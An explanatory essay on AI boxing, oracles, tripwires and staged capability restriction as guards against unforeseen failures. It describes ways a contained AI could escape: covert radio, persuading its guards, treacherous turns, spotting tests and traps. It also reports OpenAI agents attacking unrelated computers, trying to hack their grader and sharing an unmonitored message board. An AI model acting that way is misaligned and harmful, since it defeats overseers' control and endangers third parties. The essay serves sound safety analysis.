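# Whether containing AI or restricting its capability can guard against unknown problems

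## What containment is, and what makes a problem unknown

AI containment, often called boxing, means running an AI in an environment that limits what it can receive from the outside world and what it can do to that world. The environment might be a computer with no network connection in a locked room, or software that lets a program access only certain files. People who argue about containment are mostly concerned with systems far more capable than today's, up to superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some would keep such a system in a box, or hold its abilities below a set level, until someone has shown it to be safe.

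Developers want a box because they do not know what the AI will do, but whoever builds it has to decide what to block, which requires some idea of what the AI might do. The dispute over this proposal starts from that difficulty.

John Danaher gives a small example in his commentary, on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the builder removes the robot arms and anything else the AI could use to break out, the AI could still generate radio waves by shuffling electrons around inside its processor, and so manipulate nearby devices. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, might prevent this. Danaher then asks how many readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it. Both supporters and skeptics of containment can use the example, since someone did think of radio and the remedy is simple,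 but nobody can say how many other channels no one has thought of yet.

### Containment, capability restriction and alignment

Danaher describes an AI as having a sensor that takes in information, a processor that works on it, and an actuator that acts on the world. Containment restricts the sensor and the actuator. Physical containment removes actuators, while informational containment limits what information goes in and out. The most extreme version is a machine that receives typed questions and can answer only "yes" or "no". Even this machine affects the world, because a person reads the answer and may act on it, which is why Bostrom thinks a perfectly isolated system is virtually impossible. An AI that could send nothing out would also be pointless, because nobody could use it.

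Capability restriction means limiting how able an AI is, or who may use which abilities, whatever its goals are. Bostrom calls one version "stunting", which means giving the AI slow hardware, less memory, or data from a single narrow field such as peptide chemistry. He sees a dilemma here, because a heavily stunted AI is just another piece of dumb software, but a lightly stunted one may overcome its handicap. More recent methods include filtering dangerous material out of training data and making a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability. Both appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists and officials from 13 countries discussed in May 2026. Restriction is staged when developers raise capability or access step by step and make each step depend on tests or safeguards, as in the threshold policies of AI companies.

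Bostrom classes both boxing and stunting as "capability control", but they fail differently. A brilliant AI in a sealed room is contained but unrestricted, and if the containment has a flaw, the AI may be able to use all its abilities on the outside world. A feeble AI on the open internet is restricted but uncontained. Only its lack of ability limits the harm it can do, so its safety depends on whether its makers have judged that ability correctly.

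Unlike containment or capability restriction, alignment means giving an AI acceptable goals, so that it does not try to do harm. The Singapore agenda defines alignment somewhat more broadly, to include intended behaviour and values as well as goals, and notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Containment and capability restriction are attractive largely because they do not depend on the AI's goals. If they work, they work even when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell whether it has. An aligned AI could still make mistakes, so the same agenda also recommends sandboxing ordinary AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), which means confining them to controlled environments so that their errors do not spread.

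### Three grades of ignorance

"We don't know what could go wrong" can describe at least three quite different situations, and ordinary engineering has examples of each.

Engineers know that a steam boiler can burst when the pressure rises too high, and they know why. They may not know how likely this is for a particular boiler with a particular operator. This is a known failure of uncertain probability, and engineers can act on it despite the uncertainty. They fit a valve that releases steam above a certain pressure, and the valve works whether the chance of a burst was one in a hundred or one in a million.

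Programmers know less about the problems in a large new computer program. They can be nearly certain that it contains errors and that some will cause known types of failure, such as crashes or spoiled data, but they do not know which line is at fault or what input will trigger the failure. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) counts unexpected failures in complex new software among the events for which it is hard to determine adequate probabilities. The programmers cannot repair an error they have not found, but they can keep backups and release the program to a few users first.

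The third case is an unknown problem in the strict sense, a failure that nobody has yet described when designers settle on their safeguards. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerator coolants, and by the usual tests these were a good choice, inert and less hazardous than the substances they replaced. In 1974, scientists first proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Before then, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of hazards that regulators were slow to deal with, nobody had appreciated even "the very possibility" of an ozone hole, let alone its likelihood.

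Scholars have not settled on terms for what is unknown. The European Environment Agency uses "risk" where people know all the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities, "uncertainty" where they have no adequate basis for the probabilities, and "ignorance" where some of the outcomes are unknown. Hansson's "uncertainty" also covers unknown outcomes. So two careful writers may both call a technology uncertain and disagree about whether anyone could have listed its dangers.

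A problem that surprises the people in charge may already be known to someone else. The European Environment Agency separates institutional ignorance, where the relevant information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the decision-makers, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it, as with the danger to the ozone layer in 1950. In the 1960s a British expert body, the Swann Committee, anticipated many of the later difficulties with giving antibiotics to farm animals, but scientific over-confidence in the drugs' safety then outweighed its caution. That was a known failure mode, meaning one that somebody had described well enough to test for or block, and better communication could have helped.

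Whether a problem counts as unknown also depends on how specifically it is described, and no fact about the machine determines which description is right. Before anyone mentioned radio, a builder could already have described the failure in general terms, as an AI getting a signal out through an overlooked channel. Under that description, the radio problem resembles the software error, since its type is known but its details are not. But the builder might never have thought of the specific problem, an AI that broadcasts by shuffling electrons in its own processor.

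Much of the argument about containment seems to go wrong because the two sides mean different things by unknown problems. Supporters who say that containment guards against the unforeseen often mean escape routes they have not listed but whose general type they understand. When the physicist David Deutsch (2005) objects that no precaution can avoid problems we do not yet foresee, he means problems like the ozone hole. A boiler valve's perfect record therefore does not refute his objection, and the ozone hole is not a reason to stop fitting valves.

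### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and regulators use the term "precautionary principle" for a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. They were arguing about these rules long before anyone proposed applying them to AI. The rules differ so much that two people can both endorse the principle and want opposite things.

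Under the weak form, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective protective measures. This rule removes one excuse for inaction, but it does not forbid any activity or place a burden of proof on anyone.

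The strong form requires whoever proposes an activity to show first that it is safe. The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), ten years older than the Rio text, contains a version of this requirement. It says that proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an announcement by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, reports that a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others placed the burden of proof on the proponent in general. The network interpreted this to mean that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness, which is a heavier demand than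 showing that its benefits outweigh its damage.

European regulators take a middle position on the burden of proof. In *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), the European Commission accepted that a producer may sometimes have to supply the proof, but refused to make this a general rule. Producers bear the burden from the start for some classes of product, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to the European Union's summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*. For other products, the authorities decide case by case. The Commission also wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to review as new evidence comes in.

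For unknown problems, the important difference is what triggers each rule. The Rio wording requires a threat, which someone must have at least roughly described. The Commission said explicitly that using the principle "presupposes that potentially dangerous effects" have been identified. Neither text would have applied to CFCs in 1950. The Charter comes closer to covering unknown problems because lack of understanding is enough to stop an activity, although someone must first have judged the activity likely to pose a significant risk. But nobody fully understands the possible ill effects of any new technology, so a regulator who took the clause literally could stop nearly all new technologies.

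The weak form of the precautionary principle would let a government require containment without proof that an AI would do harm, as long as someone could identify a serious threat and containment was worth its cost. The strong form would require the developer to show that the system was safe before releasing it or, in some versions, before building it. People who say "precaution" in this debate do not always say which form they mean.

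### Failure-specific and general safeguards

Precaution concerns when to act. To decide what protection to build, the AI debate needs a distinction engineers make between failure-specific and general safeguards. A failure-specific safeguard detects or blocks one described failure mode. Examples are the boiler valve and the detector Bostrom would place around a boxed AI to shut the project down if the AI made any attempt at radio communication. A general safeguard, such as a barrier, a safety margin or a limit on scale, is meant to limit harm whatever its cause.

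Hansson shows that the line is less clear in practice than in theory. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. Engineers usually set a separate factor for each failure mechanism, such as permanent deformation or fatigue. But in standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors also cover errors in the theory, human mistakes in the design and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". Strength added to guard against one mechanism thus helps against others, though presumably only those that work by straining the structure. Doubling a bridge's strength, for example, does not make a ship's captain any less likely to hit it in fog.

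Chains of barriers are the clearer example. Swedish engineers plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround the canisters with bentonite clay and bury everything deep in rock. Hansson writes that having all these barriers would not be necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis. The engineers include them anyway because the copper might fail in a way nobody included in the calculations, and the clay may still hold the waste if that happens.

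Hansson makes the same point with a ship. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and lifeboats for only about half the people on board. He imagines that a shipbuilder now presents a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and that analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still include them, because the calculation could be wrong, and it is hard to see how any calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error.

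Containment guards against a particular kind of harm, whatever the cause. A lifeboat is similar: it helps whether the ship has hit an iceberg, a mine or something no naval architect has considered, but it doesn't help against food poisoning. An AI box can work regardless of why an AI would try to get out, so its builder doesn't need a list of motives or plans, but does need either a list of the channels it could use or a barrier that closes even unlisted ones.

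Other general measures concern how large a surprise could be. The European Environment Agency observes that, in hindsight, people knew from the start that CFCs were new, would last a long time and would spread everywhere, which was enough reason to be wary without suspecting any particular harm. If regulators had screened out chemicals that persist and build up in living things, later surprises would probably have been smaller.

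Resilience, the ability to absorb and repair harm after it appears, is another form of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the word more broadly to include some prevention. Its examples fall on both sides of the engineers' distinction. Screening orders for synthetic DNA guards against one described danger, the making of a biological weapon, while offline backups let an organisation rebuild its computers after many kinds of failure. The experts found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against harm from AI.

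### Where the positions divide

Four positions have developed around these distinctions. Defenders of boxing think that people could study a powerful AI behind good barriers and put it to some use, and that an imperfect box is much better than none. Advocates of staged restriction would let capability rise only as tests and safeguards keep up. More pessimistic writers expect any box to fail against a superintelligence and conclude that nobody should build such an AI. Deutsch and others who agree with him seek safety in the faster growth of knowledge and the ability to correct mistakes.

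These camps disagree somewhat about values, but more about what would happen. They disagree about whether confining a machine that can think would itself create the danger, and whether general safeguards would stop failures that nobody has listed. Much also depends on whether people would survive the first serious mistake. If it brought ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, a policy of repair would fail because nobody would be left to use the lesson. If the early mistakes are survivable, the remaining question is whether people discover unforeseen problems sooner by holding a technology back and studying it, or by using it.

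## The case for keeping a powerful AI in a box

An AI can harm people only if something passes from its computer to the outside world, such as a signal in a cable, the movement of a machine, or words that somebody reads and acts on. The case for boxing rests on this, because blocking a route guards against every motive or mistake that could cause harm through it, including those nobody has thought of yet.

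Prison guards do not have to know what a prisoner would do outside, and containing an AI works in the same way. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) want researchers to be able to run tests safely "even on AGIs with unknown motivations and capabilities". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks. Containment does not depend on knowing the AI's motivations, but unknown capabilities are harder to deal with, since a wall that holds one prisoner may not hold a stronger one.

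*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds a political argument. If libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists each built an AI that acted in the world on its own and that they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, so the machines would differ greatly. But if the same groups set out to build a safe AI that only answered questions, they would all describe a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper tries to quantify this advantage using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. Human values take a far longer description than "stay in the box and answer accurately", so by its reasoning the safe question-answerer would be many orders of magnitude easier to build.

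The paper warns against taking that estimate too literally, and its later pages give a reason. A rule telling a machine to stay in one place is short in English, but the machine could follow it only if it correctly understood space, time and its own location, and nobody knows how to write that understanding down. The political argument, however, does not depend on the estimate. Rival governments might well accept a common standard for boxes even though they could never accept one for values.

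### Bostrom's methods of capability control

Bostrom describes four ways to limit what an AI can do: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. Danaher explains in his commentary that builders would have to put any of these in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too late. Each method protects against some problems that nobody has described, but they rely on different assumptions.

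**Physical boxing** relies on the builder having found every way the machine could affect the physical world, or on the barrier happening to block the ways the builder missed. Bostrom worries that a box may give its owners a false sense of security. A team that trusts its box may build and study a more dangerous system than it otherwise would, so a missed escape route would lead to more damage.

**Informational boxing** assumes that people can tell which information is harmless. Limiting an AI's output would hinder any scheme that needed long or detailed messages, including schemes nobody has imagined, but it gives no protection when the content of a permitted answer is harmful. Limiting its input is weaker still, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the wording of a question. Its makers could not measure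 how much they had revealed, so these disclosures would be "errors we couldn't even know we had committed".

With **incentives**, the builder sets things up so that the AI gains more by cooperating than by cheating. In the version Danaher finds most interesting, the AI wants only certain secret strings of numbers, which people hand over one at a time and would destroy if the AI tried to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it could ever have (utility is its measure of how well things have gone), the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that the AI sees at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string if it cheats, and less than a 1 percent risk if it cooperates. The next string alone then makes cooperating worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, of the remaining utility. If losing a string ended the supply, cheating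 would be worth at most 98 percent, even if success brought all the remaining strings at once.

This calculation doesn't assume a particular way of cheating, so it could deter methods that nobody has thought of. But it depends on what the AI believes. An AI that thought its guards had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it might prefer to cheat. The AI might also come to distrust the people who hold the strings, since they could fall ill, make mistakes or lose power, and it might then take precautions that endangered everyone else. Above all, the scheme works only if the AI wants the strings and nothing else, so unlike boxing, it depends on the AI's goals.

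**Stunting**, or limiting an AI's abilities, assumes that an AI needs ability to cause serious harm. Where this is true, stunting offers protection that containment does not, because a weak AI may be unable to use an escape route its builders overlooked. It does not prevent ordinary errors, which weak programs make all the time. The builders also have to know which limits matter. An AI trained only on data about one narrow field might infer facts about other fields from that data, or work them out by reasoning alone, so the builders would have to predict what a mind better than their own could infer.

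**Tripwires** shut the project down when the AI crosses some line. Bostrom suggests detecting attempts to breach the box, regularly testing the AI's abilities for new skills or unusually fast improvement, and monitoring its internal processing for suspicious changes, for example in how it represents its final goals. All of these depend on danger producing, early enough, a warning sign that somebody chose in advance. The shutdown is a general safeguard, since it stops whatever the AI was doing, but the detector is closer to a failure-specific one. It can catch an unforeseen plan that happens to involve a sudden jump in ability, but it will miss one that involves no sign on the list. Bostrom also expects developers to lose patience with alarms that keep halting their work, a weakness that doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence.

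The methods can support one another because they rely on different assumptions. If the builder has missed an escape route, a tripwire may still detect the AI using it, and a stunted AI may never find it. The combination is weakest when one surprise defeats several methods at once. For instance, an AI much more capable than its makers believed might find the escape route, recognise the tripwire and overcome the stunting.

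### The oracle

A boxed AI still needs a way to be useful. The usual proposal is an oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Its owners might ask whether a theorem is true or why a bridge fell down, and people would act on the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which summarises and extends the same work, calls oracles "strictly safer" than AIs that act for themselves, though not safe.

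Because an oracle only answers questions, its owners can check it by asking questions they could have answered themselves, given enough time, and verifying a random sample of the answers. They should choose the sample after the oracle has replied, so that its answers can't depend on which ones will be tested. If a thousand sampled answers are all right, the owners can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers to such questions are wrong. This test is unusually general because the checkers don't need a theory of how the oracle might go wrong. But it can easily miss rare failures. If an oracle gave one disastrous answer in every 10,000, a thousand checks would have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of including one. The test also covers only questions that people could have answered without the oracle, and the main reason to build one is to answer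 questions they couldn't.

Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive their owners, all of them would have to choose the same lie, which is unlikely if they differ greatly in design and motive. The check works better for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as one about the structure of a protein, because oracles lying independently would probably contradict each other. On a yes-or-no question, any oracles that lie must give the same answer. The comparison is therefore most informative when the oracles may give long and detailed answers, but such answers also give an AI the most influence.

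### Safety against use

An oracle that outputs nothing is useless, so its owners have to let some information out. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" releases at most one bit per answer, which is enough information to choose between two possibilities. Adding "undetermined" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits, and a probability given to three significant figures carries roughly ten bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences, so limiting each answer does little to limit the total information released unless the number of questions is also limited.

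Capping the number of bits an AI can output gives the builder some general protection, because it limits what any hidden message could contain, whatever its purpose. But the number of bits is a poor guide to an output's consequences. A single "yes" in reply to "Is this reactor safe to restart?" may matter more than a thousand pages of verse. The effect depends on the question and on what people have decided to do with the answer, neither of which is a property of the box.

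Containing an oracle is harder when its outputs are useful. If the oracle designs a drug, chemists synthesise the drug and patients swallow it. If it writes a program, someone runs the program, which acts with whatever permissions its user has given it. The oracle affects the world through the people it helps, even without arms or a network connection. Its owners cannot remove this influence without losing the benefit, which comes from people acting on what the oracle tells them.

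Some of an oracle's answers are much easier to check than others. If an oracle gives the factors of a large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to see whether they are right, so the user doesn't have to trust the oracle. A drug it recommends is harder to check, because a harmful effect may take twenty years to appear and may be of a kind that no trial measures. The case for oracles is therefore strongest for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It is weaker in medicine and economics, where many of the hoped-for benefits lie.

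### The reader as part of the box

Bostrom doubts that informational boxing would work, because a clever AI could manipulate the people who stand between it and the world. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* agrees that being in a box is not enough to call a superintelligence safe. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes role-played "AI-box" experiments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in which a person playing the AI persuaded a person playing the guard to release it on many but not all occasions.

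Better guards would not fully answer this objection. An engineer can block an unwanted radio signal without affecting the user, but blocking the messages people read would take away what they use the AI for. Harm can also occur without an escape. A society might come to depend so heavily on an oracle that nobody dared to turn it off, whatever it did. People would then have lost control even though the barrier was intact and every message had gone through the permitted channel. A defender of boxing can reply that governments can guard against this failure with other measures now that it has been described. That is true, but the box itself does not help prevent it.

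The objection shows that a box can stop harms nobody has described, but only where it is closed. People still have to judge each answer the AI gives, and they can judge only by what they know.

### Scientist AI

An oracle that did not aim to influence anyone would be much less dangerous to the people reading its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed this idea into a research programme. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. They note that the design resembles earlier oracles.

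Bengio and colleagues base their argument on an analysis of agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. A dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning possible actions. A person who is conscious but completely paralysed may have great intelligence and strong goals, but cannot act on them. They claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. An ordinary box removes affordances. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances, so that one protection remains if the other fails.

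They argue that the precautionary principle justifies the programme because the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They are applying the weak form of the principle to a known failure mode, since they describe in detail how an AI agent might escape human control. They come closer to the strong form when they ask whether developers should "first make sure that our experiments will not endanger humanity".

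In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how training could produce such a system. They propose to "train the AI within the box" rather than try to contain a superintelligence that already exists, so that the AI would be very unlikely to develop preferences. The training rewards a prediction only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, never for its effects on the world. The data also separate what people say from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe goes into the data as evidence that the company said so, and the system has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

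The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. In slightly simplified form:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor could cause great harm only by underestimating danger on many questions in a coordinated way, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. The theorem takes these expectations as assumptions, so it applies to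 real training only as far as that training satisfies them.

For unknown problems, the paper's most important qualification is that its theorem measures safety against the best estimate anyone could make from the available data, which may not reveal the relevant hazards. An honest predictor trained in 1950 on everything then known about CFCs would presumably have rated them a safe coolant. Scientist AI is a proposal to remove one source of danger, the machine's own hidden aims, including those nobody has described, but it doesn't protect against hazards that its makers don't know about and its data don't reveal.

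The theorem doesn't cover misuse either. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They would have a second copy of the system estimate the harm in each question or answer and block those above a threshold, but they say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. The approach also has a practical drawback. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most designs that aim at safety from the start either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from how developers train the best current models.

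### Containment before alignment

Scientist AI lacks part of boxing's appeal because its safety depends on the machine's internals, which outsiders may find difficult to verify. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, puts external controls first. In a January 2026 post on X, quoted in a news report headed *Microsoft AI CEO*, he wrote that "you can't steer something you can't control", and that without containment, alignment amounts to "asking nicely".

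In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that nobody knows what might emerge from a system that keeps improving itself, and says he has met no developer or researcher with a reassuring answer. He argues that such a system would need containing and aligning "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. This argument from unknown problems is a reason to put containment before alignment, since alignment that succeeds today may not last through the next round of improvement.

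Mustafa Suleyman uses "containment" to mean more than keeping an AI in a box. In a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defined it as always being able to slow or completely stop a technology at any stage of its development or use. The mechanisms in his book *The Coming Wave* are legal, cultural and political as well as technical, according to a summary in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*. The same summary lists earlier attempts to hold back technologies, from the crossbow to the printing press, none of which worked in the long run. That record mostly concerns whole societies trying to keep an invention out, so it is poor evidence about whether a laboratory can confine one machine, though better evidence about whether every laboratory would do so.

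Suleyman proposes building systems for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy, which he expects to be easier to contain. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a set of difficult published medical cases, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at best. The result supports his claim that a specialised system can be very useful, but it does not show whether such a system is easier to contain.

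Competition makes the policy hard to follow. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes that Microsoft's approach could cost more or work less efficiently than rivals' methods with fewer safeguards. In the same report, Suleyman said that Microsoft was also pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to improve itself, "and we should". Yet by his own account, self-improvement makes containment a permanent task. By December 2026 he was stating a stricter condition, which The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes as "if we can't align it we should not build it". But a developer can hardly learn whether a new kind of system can be aligned without building some version of it, and that version has to run somewhere during testing.

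### A box for testing

The more cautious defenders of boxing propose it for weaker systems, early in development. Bostrom told a reporter that limits on an AI's capabilities could help at that stage, but that people could not expect to hold a superintelligence "forever, or even for a short time" (Hot Air, *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us*, 2015). On this view, the box has to hold only a weaker system for as long as researchers need to examine it, so it doesn't matter that a superintelligence would eventually talk its way out. An imperfect barrier may be enough for that, and it protects the researchers from unknown failures while they try to identify some of them.

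The reply assumes that researchers can tell when the system is still weak enough, and that it behaves similarly inside and outside the box. Both assumptions become less safe as the system becomes more capable. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers leaving forbidden but tempting resources where the AI could take them. This test could reveal betrayal early in development, but it would be nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. The paper compares it to the Garden of Eden, where the apple was a worthwhile test only because Adam and Eve were less clever than God.

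Temporary boxing also needs a plan for what follows. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI could meanwhile overtake the controlled one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. The value of the delay therefore depends on what researchers can learn from the boxed system before someone else builds a similar one without a box.

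## The case for limiting capability in stages

A test on a weak AI is useful only if the weak AI goes wrong in roughly the way a stronger one would. Supporters of staged restriction expect that it usually will. They accept that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a very capable AI, but they think this is unnecessary because a problem nobody could have foreseen while working with one generation may appear in a mild form in the next. If developers raise capability in small steps and stop after each one to look for trouble, they can describe the problem and fix it before building the generation in which it would be disastrous.

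Supporters of this argument accept much of what Deutsch says about foresight. They want people to survive the first appearance of an unknown problem and have time to respond. They do not expect a pause to prevent such problems altogether.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the industry encountered a very serious danger before it could do much harm.

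Limiting capability in stages helps little if nobody notices what happens at each stage, and this warning was nearly missed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the models OpenAI was training had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

### Whether danger grows gradually

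The main premise of the argument is that dangerous behaviour grows gradually enough to give warning. Suppose that a problem first becomes noticeable at capability level *d* and first becomes unrecoverable at a higher level *r*. Developers who test after every step can be sure of meeting the problem in its mild form only if

largest step in capability ≤ *r* − *d*

If developers increase an AI's capability in large steps, they may see no sign of a problem before it becomes disastrous. Smaller steps can help only if the problem becomes noticeable while developers can still recover from it.

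For an unknown problem, nobody knows *d* or *r*, so nobody can calculate how small the steps should be. Anthropic's safety policy originally fixed a margin in advance, a sixfold buffer between a model's tested level and the level of concern, but the company dropped this figure in 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

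There is some reason to expect gradual growth, because most complicated abilities are made up of simpler ones. If a harmful task has ten steps that must all succeed, an AI that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the task about 11 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete it about 60 percent of the time. Anyone who counted only completed tasks would think a dangerous ability had appeared rather suddenly. A tester who measured the separate steps would have seen steady improvement and could have raised the alarm earlier. But the tester has to know the steps, which means somebody has already described the task as a danger. With an unknown problem, people see only the completed failures, which can arrive suddenly.

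An AI might also hide the warning signs. In one version, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, and stops once they no longer can. Even if its abilities grew gradually, its good behaviour at one level would be no evidence that it was safe at the next. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it also lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

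Even when a danger grows gradually, pausing too far below it gives no useful warning. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, pauses are most informative just below the dangerous level, where misjudging the size of the next step would also do the most harm.

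### The precedent of recombinant DNA

Biologists restricted a new technology in stages in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and ten other scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of work until someone had assessed the hazards.

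About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume behind barriers that matched its estimated risk, which they graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the lowest grade. Riskier experiments required special cabinets, sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes.

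In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. Scientists then tested whether the feared dangers were real. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the altered bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. As such evidence came in, the institutes relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions. In 2008, Berg wrote that researchers around the world had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident.

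Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their work, grade a risk they don't understand, and loosen the rules as they learn. It is weaker evidence that working in stages reveals unknown dangers in time, because the epidemic they feared was apparently never likely. The barriers did not have to contain a real catastrophe, and the biologists learned mainly that they had been too worried.

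The comparison with AI also fails in ways that make AI developers' task harder. The biologists kept working with much the same bacteria, so a result from 1977 still held in 1980, whereas what AI developers learn about one model may not be true of the next. Biologists could also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, because they only needed them to copy DNA, but an AI's usefulness and its danger often come from the same abilities. An AI, unlike a bacterium, may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. And the institutes could enforce their rules by withdrawing grants, but the leading AI companies compete with one another and spend their own and their investors' money.

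In 2019, OpenAI tried a staged release of GPT-2, a program that generated text. It had built four sizes but at first published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. It published the others over the next nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but GPT-2 was so weak by today's standards that releasing every size at once would almost certainly not have been catastrophic either. OpenAI had also built the full model before the first release, so the stages could reveal misuse by the public but not any danger that might arise in training.

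### How a threshold policy works

The leading AI companies now have threshold policies, which base a model's safeguards on what it can do. A company first names a danger and chooses tests for the abilities that would make it possible. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious, and decides which safeguards a model must have once it reaches that level.

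Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, a model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests and answers, pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, and guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model would reach it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

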